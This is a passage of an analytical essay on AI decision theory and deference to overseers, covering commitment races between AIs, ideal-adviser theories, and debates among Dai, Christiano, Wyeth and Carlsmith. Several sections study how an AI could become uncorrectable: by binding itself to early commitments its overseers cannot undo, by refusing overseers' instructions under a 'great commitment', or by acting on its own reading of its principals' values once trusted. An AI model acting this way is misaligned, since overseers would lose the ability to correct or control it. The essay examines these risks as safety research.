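But a correction that nobody expects can make things worse. Suppose the researcher studies only the code, knows nothing about the AI's overseers, and releases the virus. If the overseers have just installed the patch, the AI refuses and loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Similarly, if a predictor left the closed box empty because of the AI's old code, an AI newly corrected to one-box gets nothing, when the old version would have got $1,000. The overseers would do well to make it widely known that they intend to correct this kind of mistake.

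Correcting an AI's decision theory doesn't recover what the AI has already lost. How much this matters depends on what the AI controls. An AI that manages $200 million of somebody's savings can't lose more than that in one of these games unless it can borrow, and people who don't trust its decision theory can give it less to manage. These losses are no worse in kind than those from ordinary bad investments. It is much more serious if the AI gives away something that its overseers need in order to correct it, such as control of the computers it runs on.

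In such cases the time until the correction matters a great deal. Suppose an AI with a bad decision theory has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake of this kind. The chance that it makes one before people correct it is then:

- if they take 5 years: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%
- if they take 100 years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Nobody knows the real figure, and it may well change as AIs become more powerful and interact more with each other. But deference can keep the risk small only if people find the better theory reasonably soon and the AI still defers to them when they do.

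### Racing to commit

An AI might stop responding to correction without rebelling against anyone, because some decision theories create strong pressure to make binding commitments early. Nobody can reverse a binding commitment later, including the people who oversee the AI.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this pressure among agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. A blackmailer and his target can get into the same race to commit first.

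Which agent counts as committing first depends on which one learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to adapt, not on which one commits earlier in time. If other agents can predict an AI's thoughts, the AI may want to commit before it has thought much, because the longer it thinks, the more it learns of commitments that it would then give in to. Adopting an updateless decision theory is like making a very large number of commitments at once, so such an AI has a reason to adopt one as soon as possible.

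Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas about what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 100 computers, of which the second AI can use at most 50. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which here is 50 computers each. A rival rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which here is 67 for the first AI and 33 for the second. Both rules are reasonable. But if the first AI has committed to fight anyone who offers it less than 67, and the second to fight anyone who offers it less than 50, they would need 117 computers to avoid a fight.

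Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent AI could make this mistake, because the pressure is to commit before becoming wise enough to see the problem. The AIs would all be better off if everyone waited and learned more, but each one gains by committing a little earlier. A sceptic of updateless theories has similarly argued that the world is so complicated that any agent's starting beliefs will leave out a lot, so it will have to commit long before it knows enough to do so confidently.

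The strength of the pressure depends on which other agents the AI expects to meet. Bullying works against agents who give in, but if the AI expects to meet many who will fight back however much it harms them, bullying will mostly lead to damaging fights. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big.

A deferential AI may still be under pressure to commit, because it may think its overseers would want it to. Suppose it believes that a rival is about to lock in a demand and that there is no time to ask anybody. It estimates that its overseers would hate to lose out, so it commits first. It has followed its best guess about their wishes, but if they later find that the guess came from a bad decision theory, they can't undo the commitment.

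The designers could require the AI to get approval before it binds itself to anything. It might lose some races to commit first as a result, but the requirement could also help it, since someone who needs a boss's approval before agreeing to anything is hard to bully into a quick concession. Another suggestion is a mandatory delay for everybody, during which no commitment is binding and each side can see what the others plan before deciding whether to go through with its own. Its inventor admits that the delay could lead to new races.

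Designers may also make a commitment without noticing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflicts between AI systems, describes how this could happen in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In the model, each side can restrict its own future behaviour before negotiations finish, including by deciding to follow a particular decision theory or by handing the remaining choices to a successor. An agent may want to make some partial commitments early and delay the final one. On this view, designers who give an AI a provisional decision theory, or instruct it to defer to people, have already made a commitment that affects any later negotiation.

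Some early commitments should be fairly safe. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, the AIs that want 117 computers between them might agree that, if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. Neither has to change its idea of fairness or give up bargaining power. But an earlier commitment could rule out such an agreement, and DiGiovanni warns that the AIs or the humans working with them might make one.

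Researchers have only recently begun to test how willing current AI models are to make commitments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a first brief report on the subject.

### Whether the philosophy can wait

Christiano considered a general version of these worries in 2016. People have discovered several strange arguments that seem to matter for what one should do, including ones about blackmail by future superintelligences, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and a person who promises an absurdly large reward for a small payment. People may discover more, and an AI that hasn't settled the philosophical questions might respond badly to one.

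He thought this argument had some merit but had little to do with AI, because people without AI could respond to the same surprises just as badly as an AI that follows their judgement. If the danger is real, it is a reason to study these questions whether or not AI is involved, but he thought they looked much less urgent than making AI controllable. In his view, someone would be as interested in them as MIRI was only if they thought that decisions about AI involve a long-term commitment.

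Even if Christiano is right that people and AIs would make the same mistakes, an AI's mistakes could last far longer because it could bind itself to early commitments. When Kokotajlo first heard of updateless decision theories, he resolved to follow one from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. People often make rash resolutions and drop them, but an AI with equally bad judgement could alter its code and be stuck with the result. It may also find it much easier than a person would to prove to others that it will carry out a threat.

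Designers can prevent some of this by not letting the AI change its own code, but people can use AI to bind themselves too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers agreements that people could make only before or soon after AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Forethought guesses that deals in which major powers agree to share resources are the most promising, though also the hardest to arrange. This is plausible, because a country that knows it will win has little reason to share. People who wait until they properly understand bargaining and decision theory may therefore miss the chance to make some good agreements. Forethought also recommends more thought about how to void an agreement that turns out badly, which would restore some of the benefits of correction.

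Many people who work on AI safety would still build intent-aligned AI first, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, and leave most of the philosophy until later. In one version of this plan, everyone gets such an AI, the world becomes rich enough that nobody is in a hurry, and people then work out together what they care about. People still have to do the philosophy, but with better tools and more time. A critic replied that even leaving everything to future people requires some choices about how to do so. A defender agreed, but thought the choice could be as small as taking no action and letting future people decide, and that many ways of handing over the decision might work.

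This seems right about most of philosophy. It is less convincing about commitments, because the AIs might have to deal with them before anyone has had the long discussion. One researcher who studies commitment races thinks people can safely leave some of these problems to AI, but not as many as the plan assumes. An AI could be excellent at science and engineering and still be bad at commitment races, which are very different from most of what it has practised. There may also be no single correct decision theory for all intelligent AIs to converge on. In that case, an AI that sincerely wants to help could take risks with other agents that we would consider reckless, even though they seem reasonable by its own standards.

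The same researcher suggests that, at a minimum, people could tell intent-aligned AIs to be especially careful with decisions that depend on disputed questions in decision theory, particularly when there is no time to consult a human. People could do this without settling those questions, but they would need to know enough to answer sensibly when an AI did consult them. This would take much less research than finding the correct theory, and Christiano could probably accept it, since the AI would still be deferring to people.

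A 2026 proposal might also make the early stages easier. Its author asks readers to suppose that functional decision theory and its relatives were never about which choices are rational, and to call them "commitment theory" instead. The author doesn't think this picture is ultimately right, but hopes it will make the theories' advice easier to accept. Everyone agrees that committing to something in advance can be good. The author therefore proposes making a single "great commitment" now, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Suppose a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he reaches the city. In the city, he has nothing to gain by paying. If he has made the great commitment, he will pay anyway, so she predicts this and rescues him.

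The author says that this leads to the same choices as functional decision theory, seemingly without anyone having to believe that they can affect a prediction made in the past. The author thinks questions about affecting the past come back when somebody tries to show that the choices are rational. But a supporter of causal decision theory doesn't have to show that, and can make the commitment without changing their mind about what is rational. They also don't have to know exactly what the commitment covers, since commitment theory is meant to work that out. The proposal is quite close to Christiano's in that the agent adopts the answer now and finds out later what it is.

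The great commitment also has the same weakness as Son of CDT. A causal agent that makes it at 7 a.m. has no reason to extend it to predictions made at 6. The author thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has ever predicted them accurately enough to distinguish someone about to make the commitment from someone who already follows functional decision theory. This is probably true of people, but an AI's developers may keep copies of its earlier versions, and a thief with one of those copies would be in the same position as the researcher in Retro Blackmail.

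The commitment also creates a difficulty for deference. In a version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The left box is transparent and contains a bomb that will burn them to death. The right one will cover their living room in glitter. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it expected them to take the right box if they saw a bomb in the left one. Otherwise it would have left that box empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Beforehand, it looks good to commit to taking the left box, since this almost certainly saves hours of cleaning. Someone who has made the great commitment and then sees the bomb must still take the left box.

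An AI that had made the same commitment would take the left box even if its overseers told it not to. The commitment protects the AI from blackmailers, because nobody can persuade it to give in, but also prevents its overseers from correcting it.

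## Whether an idealised person would reason well enough

Letting people correct an AI's decision theory later helps only if they end up with a better one. Every other way of delegating the problem has the same requirement, since Christiano's judge, Hugh and the team of emulated researchers must all eventually reach good conclusions, including about decision theory. It isn't obvious that a person would do so, even with unlimited time and excellent tools. Philosophers were debating idealised people of this kind long before anyone proposed that an AI follow their judgement.

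### Ideal advisers

In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed about their situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

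Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views, and lists John Rawls and Richard Brandt among the others who developed them. They appeal partly because they seem to explain how anyone could compare two very different lives. A person who knew what each would be like could say which one they wanted for themselves. Loeb (1995) says such theories combine the intuition that a person's good must have some connection to what moves them with the intuition that people's motives improve when they know the facts.

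Railton requires his adviser to be free of lapses in instrumental rationality, meaning failures to choose good means to one's ends. This requirement hardly matters for Lonnie, but it is a serious difficulty for decision theory, where people disagree about what counts as a lapse. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is a lapse on the evidential view, while taking only one is a lapse on the causal view. So nobody could build an adviser to Railton's specification without already knowing the right decision theory. Designers would have to start with an actual person and hope that reflection removes the mistakes.

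### Copying an ideal self or taking its advice

Michael Smith distinguished two ways an ideal self could determine what a person has reason to do. On the example model, it is whatever the person would do if they were fully rational. On the advice model, it is whatever their fully rational self would advise them to do, given how they are now.

Smith takes an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just lost badly and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he isn't, and if he gets that close he will probably hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. So his rational self would advise him to leave the court at once, even though it would shake hands itself.

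An AI could be in the same position if it imitates an idealised person very well in ordinary matters but gives in to threats. Suppose a rival invites it to a meeting. The idealised person would attend, ignore any threats and perhaps get a good deal. The AI copies the decision to attend, then gives the rival whatever the rival demands. If its designers had instead built it to follow the person's advice, and the person knew about its weakness, the AI would have stayed away.

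Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, thinks the example model can easily answer Smith's criticisms. One way is to count the player's temper as part of his circumstances and ask what a rational person stuck with that temper would do. Johnson also argues that if Smith's model relies on advice, it isn't really about the link between reasons and motivation. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the advice model against Johnson, arguing that the advice depends so much on the actual person's psychology that it can't yield reasons unconnected with that psychology. *Swimming Upstream* criticises a more basic part of Smith's view, his attempt to explain what a reason is by appealing to ideal rationality.

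Designers don't have to decide which model is the correct account of reasons. The squash player example still supports taking the idealised person's advice over copying them whenever an AI has faults that the person lacks. But the adviser has to know about those faults, and even the designers may not.

### Whether an ideal self could compare lives

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be informed enough to compare all the lives a person might lead. Some experiences depend on ignorance, such as living as an Amish person who knows little about the rest of society and what it offers. An adviser who already knows about everything else can't have that experience. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgement of someone who had been through this and might well have gone mad.

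Rosati worries that an adviser must have some personality, and that any personality will affect how they compare lives. Someone who hates solitude can't appreciate a hermit's life as a hermit would, and giving them the hermit's personality makes them worse at appreciating a life full of people. She also asks why the actual person should care what somebody so different wants for them. In Sobel's version of this worry, the perfected adviser regards an ordinary life much as we might regard life after severe brain damage, and concludes that the actual person would be better off dead.

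The problem of comparing lives is worst for an AI that gets its utility function from an idealised person, because that person has to score whole worlds, including everyone's lives in them. An idealised person who scores actions instead has less to compare, although some actions affect how people will live. An AI that imitates a moderately well-informed person may largely avoid the problem, since ordinary people choose careers without having tried every other life.

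Sobel's gloomy adviser is a danger for an AI that consults an idealised person. An AI that imitates one has a different problem, because the idealised person's tastes may not match the actual person's. Someone who has heard all the music ever written may be bored by the songs the actual person loves, and an AI that copied that person's tastes would never play those songs. Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want the actual person to want. Rosati's question about authority applies to both imitation and consultation.

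How much an adviser's authority matters depends on the subject. People trust an astronomer about eclipses because she knows more than they do, whatever she cares about. Similarly, if there is a fact about which decision theory is right, an adviser could deserve to be believed even if they were very unlike the person consulting them. If there is no such fact, people still need a reason to follow this particular adviser.

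People who want to use an idealised person in an AI have a reply that wasn't available to Railton. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* pointed out that ideal-adviser theories usually say what being good consists in, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a way of finding out what is good. Such a method can be useful without being perfect. It could also use several advisers. One proposal simulates several versions of the person, who start at different ages and develop differently, and has them vote and trade with each other, so that none of them has to have lived every life. A reader of *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's argument, suggested working out why people's desires change as they learn more. If the explanation is things like fun, intimacy and knowledge, we could judge lives by those directly and do without the adviser.

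### Values that don't fit a decision theory

All of these proposals still start from a real person, whose values may be too incomplete to guide an AI. Wei Dai's *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019) describes two ways this could go wrong.

The first is that people can't say how good some outcomes are. Dai's example comes from Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. When Dai tries to evaluate an outcome involving that many people, his answer is "I don't know". He says this simplifies the problem, because people may also come up with answers that are essentially random.

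A gap like this can spoil the evaluation of an ordinary choice. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of an outcome with a utility of 10 and a 1% chance of an outcome that the person can't score. If x is the missing utility, the action's expected utility is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × x = 9.9 + 0.01x

This is better than a guaranteed 9 only if x is above −90. The person doesn't know whether it is, so they can't choose, even though the strange outcome is very unlikely.

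Dai's other problem is how someone who adopts a better decision theory can carry their values over to it. People decide by a mixture of repeating what has worked before, thinking about consequences, following moral rules, and doing what fits a role such as "environmentalist" or "academic". Some of their values exist only as habits of this kind, but the new theory needs a utility for each outcome.

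Suppose a doctor never lies to patients, because that isn't what doctors do, and then adopts updateless decision theory. If her new utility function doesn't mention lies, she has lost her honesty. If it gives every lie a negative score, she should tell one lie whenever this prevents two, which her old rule never allowed. A reader of Dai's post thought it would be fairly safe to score whole histories of the world instead of its state at a given moment. The doctor could then give a low score to histories in which she herself lies, but she might still lie today to avoid lying twice next year.

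People who only want to think a bit more about consequences face a milder version of this problem. Dai says they tend to assume that the part of them that weighs consequences already contains all their real values, and he isn't sure this is safe. One reader replied that the assumption is almost always wrong in important ways, and that people around him often lost important values by making it.

One difficulty with idealised reflection is that someone who spends centuries thinking about decision theory will probably change how they make decisions. In the process, they could lose something they cared about and become someone who wouldn't notice the loss.

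Another reader asked why the old theory wouldn't show what to replace it with. It may, but the causal agent that turns itself into Son of CDT shows that the replacement can keep the old theory's mistakes. Somebody else proposed that an agent should compare what the two theories recommend in many situations, weight each disagreement by its importance, and switch if the gain in simplicity outweighs the total loss. Suppose the theories agree in situations with 99.9% of the weight, and in the rest the new one is completely wrong by the old theory's standards, which counts as a loss of 1. The total loss is then only 0.001. Someone could switch from causal to evidential decision theory, or back again, for a slightly simpler theory, because the method gives almost no weight to the cases the dispute is about.

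### Whether more time would be enough

A commenter on the same post thought that writing down human goals for use in a formal decision theory might be the last milestone, one that humanity couldn't reach in centuries of thought. But they also thought that indirect normativity makes the timing mostly irrelevant, because the designers only have to describe the work and a capable enough AI can predict how it would turn out. A project that would take a million years is then no harder to specify than one that would take a week. The commenter also wondered whether the work would still have a point, since an AI that could predict its result might achieve its purpose in some other way.

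Giving the idealised person a million years to reflect is a good answer to the complaint that philosophy is slow, as long as they would gradually get closer to the truth. The extra time is much less useful if they would go in circles or settle on a mistake in the first hundred years.

Dai has doubted for a long time that people are good enough at philosophy for this. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), he considers an AI that would take over the universe and try to lose as little of its potential value as possible. Such an AI would need answers to most of the major questions in philosophy. A mistake about decision theory, for example, could leave it making bad choices for ever. He sees three ways to supply the answers:

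- People solve the problems themselves and program in the solutions. They would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe.
- The AI uses the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without anybody understanding what doing philosophy is. Dai puts Christiano's 2012 proposal here.
- People come to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising, but he saw no sign of progress.

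He concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with much confidence until they were significantly smarter. He noted that Yudkowsky disagreed and thought the problems weren't that hard.

Dai's main objection to the black box is that nobody can test it safely. The AI seems to need superhuman abilities before it can work out what the philosophers would say, and it might do something terrible in the meantime. A reader replied that designers could put a team of philosophers into the AI's goal and leave nearly everything to them. But this reader still thought the designers would have to solve decision theory first, and called the risk of getting it wrong "more elusive" than the other risks.

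Christiano answered in the comments that an AI wouldn't need superhuman abilities to follow its overseer. Dai wasn't convinced. He argued that a human assistant can guess which philosophical arguments the boss will like from their own reactions, because their minds are similar, but an AI with no philosophical ability of its own would have to model the boss's ability from scratch. This looks like less of an obstacle now than it did in 2013, since language models learn from a great deal of human philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students.

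Christiano then asked Dai to imagine working for superintelligent aliens with very different values, and suggested that Dai could serve them nearly as well as he could serve himself. Dai agreed that he could at first, by avoiding anything the aliens would hate and leaving them in control. But if they came to trust him and made him smarter than they were, he might decide that he understood their values well enough to act without them, and be slightly but disastrously wrong. The aliens couldn't have predicted this from his earlier good behaviour. Christiano thought that Dai could foresee this danger and explain it to the aliens, who would then prefer him to be cautious.

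They agreed about more than this suggests. Christiano said that without time pressure, he would want people to think about philosophy and strategy, perhaps for a very long time and essentially unaided, before using even the most harmless computer assistance. He described the black-box approach as a form of cognitive enhancement. So he was claiming only that an AI of this kind could help people improve human philosophy, not that it is already good enough.

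### Dai and Wyeth on emulations

In September 2025 Dai raised these doubts about Cole Wyeth's plan to have an AI gradually learn to emulate a person, which Wyeth described in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Wyeth thinks this may be the only way to build a smarter AI that shares the person's values perfectly. Dai thought this claim depended on an assumption about ethics.

People start with a mix of emotions, drives, vague moral feelings and circular preferences. An AI can't maximise these until somebody turns them into consistent preferences. If there are facts about the right way to do this, an AI could learn and apply them without emulating anyone. Emulating a person might even be a bad choice, because many people would never discover those facts however long they thought, or wouldn't be interested in looking. If there are no such facts, each person has to think until they make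 up their mind, in a way that depends on their own psychology, and emulating them may be the only way to find out what they would decide.

Wyeth basically agreed that there are no such facts. He expects a person's values to be about as complicated as their mind, so that working them out exactly would require running it. But he said his plan didn't depend on this. If there is a correct way to complete one's values and only some emulations can find it, those emulations can prosper. They could also build an AI to work out the answer, with plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. If nobody could ever find it, he thought the situation would be pretty hopeless under any plan. To avoid making an early misconception permanent, people could choose the first few groups of emulations for their philosophical ability.

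Dai replied that the emulations that fail matter too. He feared that some people would do "actively terrible things" with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, and worried that others would merely waste them. Choosing philosophers would help, but they wouldn't be representative. They would include far more atheists than the general population, for instance, and many people would object to giving them so much power. He also didn't see why the first emulations would decide to upload everyone else.

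Wyeth accepted that an emulated society would need good government and that the human record isn't great, since people have laws against animal cruelty but also run factory farms. He was less worried about wasting 10 or 20% of what the universe could offer, because his aim was to stop AI from killing everyone. In *A world of competing human emulations*, another discussion of his plan, someone argued that large differences in power have always led to abuse and that uploading could create larger ones than ever. The reply was that people will put a huge amount of work into planning for this if uploading starts to look practical.

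Wyeth's answer works better for values than for decision theory. If there are no facts about what a person should value, each emulation is the authority on its own values and nobody else has to check them. But if a thousand emulations study Newcomb's problem and only some get it right, the others will be just as sure of their answers, and somebody will have to work out which ones to believe.

Wyeth also said he wasn't sure even one person's values would always settle in one place, and guessed it would depend on their environment. If their views on decision theory do too, the designers of a virtual room could affect those views by choosing which books to put in it.

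### Whether reflection converges

There is some reason to expect careful people to reach different conclusions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith says that philosophers try to make their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together by revising both, and that they can reasonably end up with different results. He suspects that for some questions, especially in ethics, no result is objectively correct. After a talk Carlsmith gave in December 2025, an audience member pointed out that two almost identical people can agree about ordinary choices but disagree badly once each searches very hard for the best thing to do, because the search leads to strange options.

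Decision theory, like ethics, relies on judgements about cases. A commenter on Dai's 2013 post compared it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. People rejected this because it seemed wrong, not because it broke a rule of logic, and then looked for a theory that avoided it. Similarly, the commenter said, decision theorists start with an intuitive idea of what winning is and look for a theory to match. Someone who thinks winning means leaving with a million dollars will prefer a different theory from someone who thinks it means getting $1,000 more than they otherwise would have.

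Many good arguments have also failed to settle the dispute. One reason to take both of Newcomb's boxes is that people shouldn't choose an option if they know that a particular alternative would leave them better off. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, an argument Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Causal decision theory seems to violate the principle for sequences.

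We can see how with a small change to Newcomb's problem. The open box now holds only $40. After choosing, but before learning what is in the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. If she bets that the predictor was right, she wins $25 if so and loses $75 if not. If she bets that the predictor was wrong, she wins $75 if so and loses $25 if not. An agent who follows causal decision theory, and expects to take both boxes, takes them. She then bets on the predictor, who is right 99% of the time. Compare this with taking one box and betting against the predictor:

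| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet that the predictor was right | $999,965 | $65 |
| Take one, bet that the predictor was wrong | $999,975 | $75 |

She ends up $10 worse off either way, which is her own objection to taking one box. Schwarz calls Ahmed's examples "great puzzles", but he hasn't become an evidentialist. A causalist can reply that each of her choices was right when she made it. Evidentialists have to accept that the smoker should give up a harmless pleasure. Both sides know about these cases, and each finds its own easier to accept. This doesn't show that they would still disagree after a thousand years, but there is little sign so far that they are getting closer.

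Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about philosophy in general. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build an AI that gets the important moral questions right. People know plenty of things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after they pass out of view. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy, even though it didn't reward anyone for getting Newcomb's problem right. He also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to build many AIs that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs the philosophical questions.

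He admits that this might not work, since good reasoning may only make someone's beliefs consistent with the intuitions they started with. Newcomb's problem poses another difficulty for Shulman's plan. It is one of the few philosophical problems we could test by experiment, but the result wouldn't settle it, because both sides already agree about who would leave with more money. Agreement between AIs would be some evidence, though not much if they all learned from the same writing. Dai, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, concludes from human disagreement that much of human philosophy must be wrong. He thinks it would be unacceptable either to impose one tradition on everyone or to have AIs reproduce them all.

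### A causalist and an evidentialist

Suppose the designers could use either of two careful people, Anna or Ben, as the deliberator, and that after idealised reflection Anna would accept causal decision theory and Ben evidential decision theory. By picking one of them, the designers would also pick the AI's decision theory, perhaps without knowing it. Delegating the question to a person wouldn't avoid the choice between the theories, which would then depend on whatever made the designers prefer Anna or Ben.

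They could consult both and act only where the two agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a rule like this for humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, so it doesn't, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so it leaves those alone. This works when little is lost by doing nothing, as with pizza toppings. But an AI facing Newcomb's problem gets nothing if it walks away because Anna and Ben disagree.

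With a larger group, the result depends on how the designers combine the opinions. If nine causalists and one evidentialist vote on the original problem, the AI takes both boxes. If the AI instead averages their scores in dollars, it takes one box. Each causalist rates taking one box $1,000 worse than taking both, but the evidentialist rates it $979,000 better, so on average it scores $97,000 higher.

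The judges could also trade. Dai says he handles his own moral uncertainty roughly this way, by giving each view a share of his resources and allowing trades between them. Anna thinks only $1,000 is at stake in the boxes, so she should be happy to let Ben decide in return for a small concession elsewhere. But the decision theory each of them holds may affect how they bargain, and therefore what deal they reach.

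Carlsmith would probably tell the designers that they needn't settle all this in advance. He agrees that AIs with a bad approach to decision theory could cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation, but thinks people only need to get the next few steps right. For those steps, Anna and Ben may agree more than their theories suggest if the designers ask them which AI to build rather than what to do in a given case. They disagree about what to do once the boxes are in front of them, but both would build an AI that takes one box from predictors who have yet to make their prediction. Ben would pay once the letter about a possible scandal arrived, but he would join Anna in wanting an AI that refuses, because such an AI loses far less on average. They would still disagree about how an AI should act if its predictor had made the prediction before the designers asked them.
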